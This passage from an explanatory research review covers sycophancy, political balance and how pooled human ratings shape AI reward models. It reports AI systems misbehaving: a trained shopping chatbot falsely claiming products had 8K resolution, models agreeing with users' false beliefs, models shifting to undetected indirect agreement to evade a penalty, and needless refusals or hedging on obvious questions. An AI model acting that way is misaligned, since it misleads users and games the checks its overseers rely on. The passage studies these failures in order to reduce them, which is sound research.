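Participants held six distinct views on gun control, for example. An answer that covered only stricter laws and a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33, although about two-thirds of participants held one of those views. A PARETO-style answer with one paragraph for each side could leave several of the six groups feeling left out.

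Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. The score rose to only 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it. Some of the missing views had more than fringe support. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each view by the number of people holding it, seven of the eight models scored below a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

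These scores measure whether people feel represented, not whether they would prefer an answer that represented more views. Stray and colleagues point out that coverage can only rise as an answer adds perspectives, but approval may fall, because one group's view can put off another group and longer answers are harder to read.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with perceived slant for the seven models and 15 questions that their study shared with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's. Models that covered more views tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most views on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study. If the pattern is real, developers who select for perceived neutrality could end up with bland centrist answers that leave out minority views. But with only seven models, a correlation this large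 could easily arise by chance.

Published evidence of this kind is still scarce. Wu and Bodhwani found only four eligible studies of Overton pluralism in work available up to mid-October 2026, and none measured coverage separately by country or subgroup.

### Hedging, refusing and length

Raters do not seem to object to cautious wording itself. According to Stanford GSB, the neutral answers that users preferred were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". But some people want a direct answer. One PARETO participant praised Grok for stating its position on gun control without trying to "sugar-coat it". Among comments on highly rated answers, 26% of those about one-sided answers praised a reasoned stance, compared with 9% of those about balanced answers.

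Hedging is harder to defend when a question has an obvious answer. Hall recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Raters would have been right to penalise that reply, but a reward model trained on their ratings might also penalise hedging on questions where people reasonably disagree.

Raters mark down refusals far more than hedged answers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, while ordinary answers won 36%. When a refusal faced an ordinary answer, it won only 4% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, did better, at 13%. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what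 the user had asked.

Most of these refusals probably had nothing to do with taking sides in a political argument. A model that declines to say whether abortion should be legal can still explain the arguments, as PARETO's balanced answers did. Zheng, Hu and colleagues studied this kind of partial help in *Let Them Down Easy!*, where 480 people rated responses to potentially harmful requests. General information without actionable detail reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Training a model to avoid politics altogether would therefore probably lose more approval than training it to present several views.

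Length could raise or lower the ratings of balanced answers. PARETO limited answers to about 150 words, so balanced answers had to shorten both arguments, and highly rated balanced answers drew less praise for clarity than the one-sided ones (72% of comments versus 87%). Without a limit, a pluralistic answer could give each side as much detail as a one-sided answer gives its one side. It would also be longer, and raters comparing two answers often favour the longer one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging to future work.

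Some alignment methods seem to produce longer answers that include more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that aligned models tend to combine in one reply information that a base model would spread over several. Prompting models instead of fine-tuning them had the same effect, so the finding doesn't show that raters' preferences were responsible.

### Balance without a challenge

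Raters may have approved of the balanced answers in PARETO partly because those answers challenged them so little. The instructions for the answers ruled out taking a side, so none set out both positions and then told the user that their own argument was weak. The questions were also about public policy, where a reader can accept that others disagree without reconsidering their own actions.

Personal questions are different. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies about their own conduct as tacit approval. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) raises the same concern about users who say they intend to do something harmful, because they are left to supply their own verdict if the assistant gives none. A person who plans to cut off their sister over a cooked dinner might rate a balanced reply highly because they read it as permission.

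## What happens to raters' differing preferences when they are pooled?

Pooling ratings from people who disagree can favour balanced answers as a compromise. Minority preferences are at greater risk of being selected against, partly because, before pooling, raters often have no answer to choose that reflects their values, and developers sometimes discard comparisons on which raters disagree.

### When no answer fits

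Raters can't choose a response that reflects their values if no candidate does, just as they can't choose a correction that no candidate offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't show this preference if every candidate response is secular.

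The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out whether models' usual answers cover the values people hold. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers took opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The analysis used two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, and "survival" (economic and physical security) versus "self-expression" (individual autonomy).

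In every country, people's preferences spread widely around a balanced midpoint. The answers 21 models gave to the same prompts in English lacked this spread, and nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. That figure excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, so it may understate how many people were content with models' usual answers. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese.

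Drawing several answers from the same model rarely produced one with traditional or survival values. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four contained the first kind and 30% the second. Making word choice more random did not reliably help. Negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely, worked better. The researchers did this by asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the two shares to 60% and 53%.

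The candidate answers also limited what a model could learn. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, had an AI judge pick the answer that best matched a chosen value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned Llama models on those choices. With independently drawn candidates, the trained models beat the originals on that value only slightly more often than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied candidates from a single model, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The win rates may be inflated because the same judge picked the training labels and scored the results, but it did both for every set of candidates.

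Meta used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 annotators. For each opening prompt, annotators chose from Llama's default answer and three others that deliberately expressed different values. The answers still differed little in agreeableness, and this is the dataset with the agreement margin of only 1.5 points.

### A preference for familiar text

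Even when the candidates include an unusual answer, raters may prefer a more conventional one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it as part of the reward:

reward = true quality + α × ln(probability of the answer under a base model)

The researchers measured an answer's familiarity by the probability a base model gave it, since a base model learns to predict ordinary text. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset. Annotators still tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

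Apart from the effect of quality, optimising this reward raises each answer's starting probability to the power γ = 1 + sα, where s is the optimisation strength. Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 2, their shares become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the rarest answer almost disappears.

The researchers measured the average probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 shouldn't be put straight into it. Part of α may also reflect a reasonable preference for better writing, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness.

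Much of the missing variety still seems to be recoverable after training. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking models for several answers together with their probabilities recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without the probabilities worked about as well.

The loss could also have causes other than preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. In another study it cites, some model families lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO.

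In their own experiments, they measured how often two answers to the same survey question matched. For three of four instruction-tuned models, the typical rate was 1.6 to 2.9 times the rate among human respondents. After fine-tuning on enough of the respondents' answers, all four models came close to the human rate. A developer can therefore restore distributional pluralism, at least on survey questions, but needs data from the population it wants to match.

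### How alike are different models?

Candidates from 21 models may have added little because different models tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar texts close together. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

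Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They re-examined 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the original study's models. About 90% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used various other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

They also object more generally that a similarity of 0.8 does not show that two answers repeat the same idea. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so this evidence does not show how much more repetitive models are than people.

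The criticism weakens the broader claim that models have converged on one or two ideas per question, but it does not undermine Meta's finding about values, which came from classifying each answer's content and comparing the results with human choices.

### Discarding disagreement

When annotators have a real choice, they often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

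Most of these disagreements concerned style. The amount of detail contributed to 38% of diverging pairs in a sample from MultiPref and 44% in one from HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. Keeping every disagreement would therefore mostly preserve different tastes in detail and formatting, and relatively few opposing worldviews. Some of the disagreements would also be noise, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that people can score the same answer very differently on different occasions.

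Developers often treat disagreement between raters as a sign of poor data and remove it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept a pair only if annotators' helpfulness scores for each answer differed by no more than two points on a five-point scale, which removed about 10% of the samples. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations, including those for the pairs left out of the original release.

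In Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered disagreement differently. They had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), then averaged the three scores that agreed most closely. They dropped a pair if even those three scores differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. They released pairs whose average rounded to zero but did not train their reward models on them.

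This procedure can turn a split vote into a clear preference. If five annotators give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the three closest are 2, 2 and 1, and their average rounds to 2. The dataset then records the second answer as better and omits the two annotators' preference for the first. Annotators in the finished dataset agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering.

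Other developers also remove or change data when there is no consensus. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a preferred output. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a preference label if two reward models support it and reverses the label if they do not.

Such filters remove real mistakes. People who checked Skywork's reversed labels agreed with 92% of them. But that check can't distinguish a careless label from a considered minority preference, because most people will disagree with both. If a filter removes the pairs that divide people most, the reward model is trained on fewer examples of the questions where a pluralistic response would be most useful.

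### Confident scores for divided pairs

A developer who keeps pairs of answers on which raters disagree may still reduce each pair to a majority vote, which exaggerates small majorities. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer. Training on their individual choices gives a reward gap of about 0.41 between that kind and the alternative. If three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the preferred kind wins about 65% of the labels and the gap grows to 0.61. With five judges, it wins 68% and the gap is 0.77. At an optimisation strength of 5, a model that started out giving each kind of answer equally often would end up giving the preferred kind 88% of the time with individual labels, 95% with three judges and 98% with five.

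Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in reward models they trained on MultiPref. When annotators agreed on a pair, a model trained on majority labels gave the chosen answer an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for a model trained on every label.

Reward models trained on every label still scored the two answers in a pair about as far apart when raters' preferences diverged as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the divided pairs from the size of this gap, and with every standard model, including two leading public ones, the results were slightly worse than random guessing. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each example and also found that reward models matched people's ratings less well when the raters' preferences differed.

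AI judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed. But when a request was ambiguous, an AI judge gave a higher average score to answers that covered several interpretations (8.5 out of 10) than to answers that asked the user to clarify (6.9).

In response, Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range when people disagree about it. The models were better than chance at identifying pairs of answers that divided annotators, but far from reliable. The best type matched standard models at predicting which answer annotators preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work by training on the proportion of annotators who chose each answer.

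### Pooled comparisons as an election

Once the comparisons are in, fitting a single reward model to them works much like an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model with unlimited data and flexibility ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other candidates:

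Borda count of A = average over other answers B of P(A preferred to B)

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count tends to favour compromises that many people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Critics complain that it also favours blandness.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question about car-free streets. One argues the left's position, one argues the right's, and one is balanced. Among the raters, 55% prefer the left's answer and 45% prefer the right's. Each rater values their preferred answer at 1, the balanced one at 0.8 and the opposing one at 0.

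If everyone always chooses the answer they value more, the left answer wins. But people sometimes choose the answer they value less, and they do so more often when they care less about the difference. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these values as rewards, the balanced answer wins.

| | Choices certain | Choices noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced beats left | 45% | 56% |
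| Balanced beats right | 55% | 58% |
| Left beats right | 55% | 52% |
| Borda count, left answer | 55% | 48% |
| Borda count, balanced answer | 50% | 57% |
| Borda count, right answer | 45% | 45% |

The balanced answer gains because people on each side only slightly prefer their own answer to the balanced one, but strongly prefer the balanced one to the opposing answer. If a model initially gave the three answers equally often, training on the noisy choices at a strength of 5 would raise the balanced answer's share to about two-thirds.

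A little noise can change the winner. If people always reject the opposing side's answer, the balanced answer has the highest Borda count once they choose it over their own side's more than about 6.5% of the time. People make that choice about 44% of the time, according to the previous section's rough conversion of approval scores for balanced answers.

Pooling therefore does not necessarily select against balanced answers. It favours them when raters are divided but object much less to a balanced answer than to the opposing one, provided that people on both sides rate the same answers.

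The compromise reduces distributional pluralism, because training can make the model give nearly everyone the balanced answer, even though nobody in the example ranks it first.

### When the list of candidates decides the result

The result of a Borda count can depend on which answers are on the list. Suppose raters always choose the answer they prefer, and the developer adds a slightly worse paraphrase of the balanced answer. Everyone prefers the original to the paraphrase, so the balanced answer's Borda count rises from 50% to 67%. It overtakes the left answer, which stays at 55%, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three answers.

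This could easily happen, because models often write many versions of the same answer. The extra versions could just as well favour a one-sided answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a developer must still decide which answers count as close.

If the developer instead labels each pair with the majority's preference, the reward model ranks answers by how many pairwise comparisons they win. In the example with certain choices, the left answer beats each rival by 55% to 45%, so it would stay in first place however many paraphrases the developer added. In the example with noisy choices, the balanced answer wins both its comparisons and comes first with or without majority labels.

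Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants the left-leaning answer to win could rank the balanced answer below the right-leaning one to lower the score of the left-leaning answer's strongest rival.

These results assume that the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model must generalize from some answers to others, which can produce stranger errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

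### A few people who care a great deal

Pooling does more harm when the minority has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on pooled preferences removes this information, even though it only mildly inconveniences most users and could decide whether others can afford college.

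Noisy choices help such a minority only up to a point. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 5 units. The information benefits users on average, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the answer that includes it wins only 41% of comparisons. Raising the minority's gain to 50 units would barely change that, because those users already choose that answer almost every time and each person gets only one vote per comparison.

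*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much average value can be lost by pooling preferences. In the car-free streets example, where values run from 0 to 1 and choices are noisy, the best answer can be worth at most 17% more to raters on average than the Borda winner. If choices depended five times as strongly on value, the best answer could be worth up to 6.4 times as much as the Borda winner. These are worst cases, and in the noisy version of the example the Borda winner is the best answer.

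More information about each rater could reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish widespread indifference from a split between two firm camps, whereas one is not. Community Alignment is better suited to this than most datasets because its typical annotator made 67 comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed another method, which estimates a range of values for each answer and scores the answer by the low end of that range. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where annotators had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The new method cut this to 13%, with a slight loss of accuracy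 in judging helpfulness. Such caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but on contested questions it would penalise any answer that divides people, including one that a minority values highly.

### Several acceptable answers

Comparisons also force raters to pick one answer when they might be happy with more than one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

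Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three raters saw each prompt and marked three answers as acceptable or unacceptable. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. They conclude that choosing a single winner hides answers with majority support.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence about Malaysia's cultural divisions than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, so the figure mostly reflects how readily people accept answers when they don't have to choose between them.

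A reward model gives similar scores to two answers that are about equally popular, and weak optimisation leaves both in use, whereas Chua and colleagues assume that the runner-up is discarded. They did not train a model, so they could not check how much variety would remain. Their point matters more when optimisation is strong.

### Counting groups separately

A developer can also avoid pooling everyone into one score. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort raters into groups with similar preferences and fit a reward model to each group. They then train the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

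maximise: (lowest average reward among the groups) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

In the car-free streets example, the left and right answers are each worth 0 to the worse-off group. The balanced answer is worth 0.8 to both groups, so it wins regardless of how large the majority is or how consistently people choose.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that training on a single reward must fall short for some groups. The guaranteed shortfall is greater for a group that is smaller or has more distinctive preferences. In their film review example, the majority wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short text and hardly cared about tone. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short, even though short, positive reviews would have suited both groups.

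The researchers set up those groups themselves, and Zhang and colleagues point out that most work of this kind has relied on simulated disagreement. Real raters may not fall into neat groups. Rewards are also hard to compare between groups, because Bradley-Terry scores measure both how much people care and how consistently they choose.

Dropping the reward model does not automatically protect minorities either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends choosing the mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. This avoids some odd results of the Borda count. But if one answer beats every other, the mix contains only that answer. In the example where raters' choices are certain, everyone would get the left answer, including the 45% who prefer the right one.

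Protecting the worst-off group can instead give a small group too much weight. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2% of simulated users rewarded an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs or steal. A method that maximises the lowest group's reward would give these users' preferences a great deal of weight if it identified them as a group. Before using such a method, a developer must decide which groups count and which of their preferences the assistant should satisfy, and can't settle either question from the comparisons alone.

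## What reduces the tilt, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy by changing how they collect ratings, how they turn ratings into rewards, or what they instruct the finished model to do. Several of these methods work in published tests, though most of those tests used small models or simulated users. The most common side effect is overcorrection, in which a model becomes cold or stops agreeing with users who are right.

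### Rating an answer after its consequences

A user gives the script for getting antibiotics a thumbs-up before the doctor refuses the prescription. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings given later would train a more honest assistant. They simulated a shop where each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot had the full list of features, but customers could learn about them only by asking it.

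Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers and chose the better of two conversations, either before the outcome was known or after seeing whether the purchase met the requirement. Training on the immediate judgments taught a small chatbot to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Satisfaction rose during this training, but the purchases got worse. Training on the hindsight judgments improved both satisfaction and the purchases.

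Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of another small model. Buying nothing scored 0, and a purchase that failed the requirement scored −1. A purchase that met it scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
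| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two versions almost equally, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

Simulating the outcome is faster than waiting for it and removes an incentive to mislead. The simulator predicts the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising the customer's hopes. This is true even if the simulator makes mistakes, although those mistakes could still train the chatbot to give bad advice.

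Both versions were trained only on shopping conversations, and the hindsight version's benefit outside them was small. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate judgments 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

Many consequences are also harder to interpret than a television's resolution. A user who does get antibiotics will probably recover from the cold anyway and may credit the pills, so a later rating could reward the script even more. Someone who cuts off a sister never finds out how an apology would have gone. A simulator could estimate what would have happened otherwise, but the developer would have to trust how it models medicine or families. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need more adaptive simulations.

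### What raters know before they choose

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers might also help, but this is untested. Outside raters can share the writer's misconception, and Chi and colleagues found that they miss many endorsements that trained annotators notice.

Fact-checking the user's claim before anyone rates the answers would address shared misconceptions more directly. In the earlier invented example, agreement won 58% of comparisons when 60% of raters held the false belief. If a fact-check persuaded half of those believers, agreement would win only 41.5%, and correction would win the majority.

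No published experiment appears to have had preference raters check an answer's claims before judging it. Sharma and colleagues told their crowdworkers not to look up the misconceptions they were judging, so repeating that test with fact-checking allowed would be a natural start. The closest existing procedure is the AI grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which assesses each claim before scoring the answer.

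Fact-checking makes every comparison slower and more expensive. It also can't settle claims about faith, values or private experience. And it wouldn't change the choice of a rater who already knows the user is wrong but prefers the kinder answer.

### Reweighting the comparisons

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing preference data by the validity of users' claims, users' openness to criticism and the topic, then reweighting it so that agreement has no advantage where users need correcting. For Chatbot Arena, the adjustment could be small. Giving a weight of 0.81 to each pair in which only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately would balance these pairs against the slightly rarer ones in which only the rejected answer did. A weight of 0.54 would make the more appropriate answer win 60% of the weighted comparisons.

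Reweighting would also discard some of the information these pairs contain about clarity and detail, but at a weight of 0.81 the loss is only about 2% of the dataset. The grader's mistakes about validity are a bigger risk. If it labels a true claim as false, reweighting encourages the model to dispute that claim.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have not trained a model on reweighted data, and OLMo 3 is a reason to doubt that reweighting would be enough. Its preference pairs already favoured correcting false premises, yet training on them made the model back down more often. Blank and colleagues tried removing suspect pairs, but this did not help, even though their filter works against other unwanted behaviours.

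They also tried the reverse, selecting the pairs that another method predicted would make the model most sycophantic. Training on these pairs raised sycophancy barely more than training on a random subset, although the same method worked on an older, more general preference dataset. When the signal is spread across so many pairs, choosing different models to write the pairs is more promising than selecting among them afterwards.

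### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Developers can correct the reward instead of changing the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with a false belief.

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the averages of e^(s × r) among agreeing answers and corrections. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−s × λ). The odds of agreement then change by a factor of

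(m₁ × e^(−s × λ)) / m₀

Agreement stays exactly as common as before training when this factor is 1. Solving for λ gives ln(m₁/m₀)/s. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, agreement would not rise anyway and no penalty is needed. Theorem 6 in the paper covers both cases:

λ* = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀) / s)

On prompts that convey a false belief, the corrected reward is r − λ* × A, where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. Every agreeing answer loses λ* and corrections lose nothing, so training can still favour clear corrections over muddled ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models that meet the no-increase condition, the one trained on this reward is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce.

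In the earlier example, with a constant reward gap of 0.355 and a strength of 5, agreement rose from 30% to 72%. A penalty of 0.355 would hold it at 30%. But a model that began at 80% could stay at 80%, because the penalty prevents an increase but doesn't reverse what the model learned in earlier stages. This seriously limits the penalty's usefulness for models that acquire most of their sycophancy during fine-tuning.

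Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. In the earlier example, where half of the prompts had a reward gap of +1 and the other half −0.29, a shared penalty of about 0.75 would keep average agreement at 30%. But agreement would double to 60% on the prompts with the positive gap and fall almost to zero on the others.

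Shapira and colleagues did not test the minimal penalty in training. As evidence that penalising agreement can work, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which tested a cruder version. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

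To test the penalty, Papadatos and Freedman had an open model comment on 300 poems, using prompts that said the reader liked or disliked the poem. The reward model then picked the best of up to 32 comments. Larger sets of comments made the chosen feedback depend more on the reader's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less when the penalty was added. Papadatos and Freedman did not train the assistant itself with the new reward, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

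### When the detector is wrong

Any such penalty needs a way to detect agreement, and optimising against detected agreement also favours agreement the detector misses. Suppose 25% of a model's answers to the antibiotics request agree openly and 70% correct the mistake. The other 5% agree indirectly in ways the detector misses, perhaps by praising the user's decision to see a doctor and suggesting ways to describe the symptoms, without mentioning viruses.

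When the model is trained at a strength of 5, with the usual reward gap of 0.355 and a penalty of 1 on every answer the detector flags, open agreement falls to 1% but indirect agreement rises to 29%. The total is about 30%, which is better than the 72% without a penalty. However, a developer who relied on the detector would believe that agreement had fallen from 25% to 1%.

Shapira and colleagues recognise this danger, which arises because a user's stance is often implicit and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. The opposite error also does harm. A detector that classifies sympathy as agreement would train the model to drop the sympathy, and one that can't identify a true claim would train it to argue with people who are right.

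### Written principles and several views

A developer who replaces raw ratings with written principles and an AI judge can state that accuracy comes before approval. Li and colleagues recommend giving user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with a needed correction. But the principles have to describe the intended behaviour precisely, because an instruction to reward supportiveness can end up rewarding agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found.

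Reversing such an instruction usually helps, but not always. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues told the judge to reward the opposite of each of their 20 values, 19 of the resulting models gave inappropriate agreement less often than the neutrally trained one. The exception was the model trained to suppress empathy, so making an assistant colder does not necessarily make it more honest.

Dropping human ratings would also discard a useful signal. Human raters may be too tolerant of flattery, but Chatbot Arena's voters strongly tend to reject unwarranted challenges, and ratings like theirs can train a model to avoid such challenges.

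For questions without a settled answer, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, replaced approval with a reward for presenting several views. The model lists its perspectives and then summarises them for the user. Its reward mainly combines two proportions, with a small bonus for following the format:

coverage = reference views matched / all reference views

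uniqueness = distinct views listed / all views listed

Suppose there are three reference views on car-free streets: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. An answer that argues for broad expansion twice in different words and then for exemptions scores 2/3 on both measures. Each listed view can match only one reference view, so a vague sentence can't match all three.

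On a test of how well answers covered reference views, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.6 when it wasn't explicitly asked for several perspectives and 27.2 when it was. After training, it scored 46.7 without being asked. Fu and colleagues report that the trained model beat a 20-billion-parameter model by a relative 37.4% on the accuracy measure. But its score fell from 54.6 on questions with five views to 42.3 on questions with ten.

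The reward doesn't depend on users' approval, so any preference they have for one-sided answers can't affect it. But it has no term for accuracy, and it gives no credit for views missing from the reference list. A language model wrote the original perspectives and people later reviewed them, so whoever compiles the list, rather than the raters, decides which views are reasonable. Diverse candidate sampling and methods that count groups separately address a different problem, the loss of minority preferences when developers pool ratings.

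### Cold answers that score well

To find out whether a remedy worked, a developer needs a test that distinguishes kindness from flattery. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, point out that *ELEPHANT* counts acknowledging a user's feelings as part of sycophancy, so a model can improve its score by ignoring those feelings. In their example, someone believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated by friends for saying so. A good reply would say that the earth is round and also respond to the humiliation.

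FIGS therefore measures two kinds of failure separately. One is sycophancy, such as giving way to pressure or offering undeserved praise. The other is poor validation, which includes ignoring or distorting what a user has shared and overriding the user's decisions. A simulated user sends five messages, adapting to each reply, and an AI judge grades the whole conversation. FIGS has 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for validation.

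Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also wrote a balanced prompt that asked for the same firmness but with proportionate warmth. The table gives failure rates for two of those four.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: poor validation |
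|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

Based on sycophancy alone, the accuracy prompt would rank first for both models. It reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but poor validation also rose in all eight, significantly in five. For Claude Fable 5.1, poor validation rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 26.2%, but by far the highest rate of poor validation, at 26.4%.

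The balanced prompt avoided most of this drawback, but Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules and don't claim that it would work as well elsewhere. The failure rates also overstate how often models fail in ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. They released FIGS for testing only, because a model trained against its judge could learn to score well without becoming more honest.

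In 94% of the sycophancy failures, the passage the judge cited came after the first reply. A remedy that appears to work on single questions may therefore fail when a user keeps pressing.

### Models that stop listening

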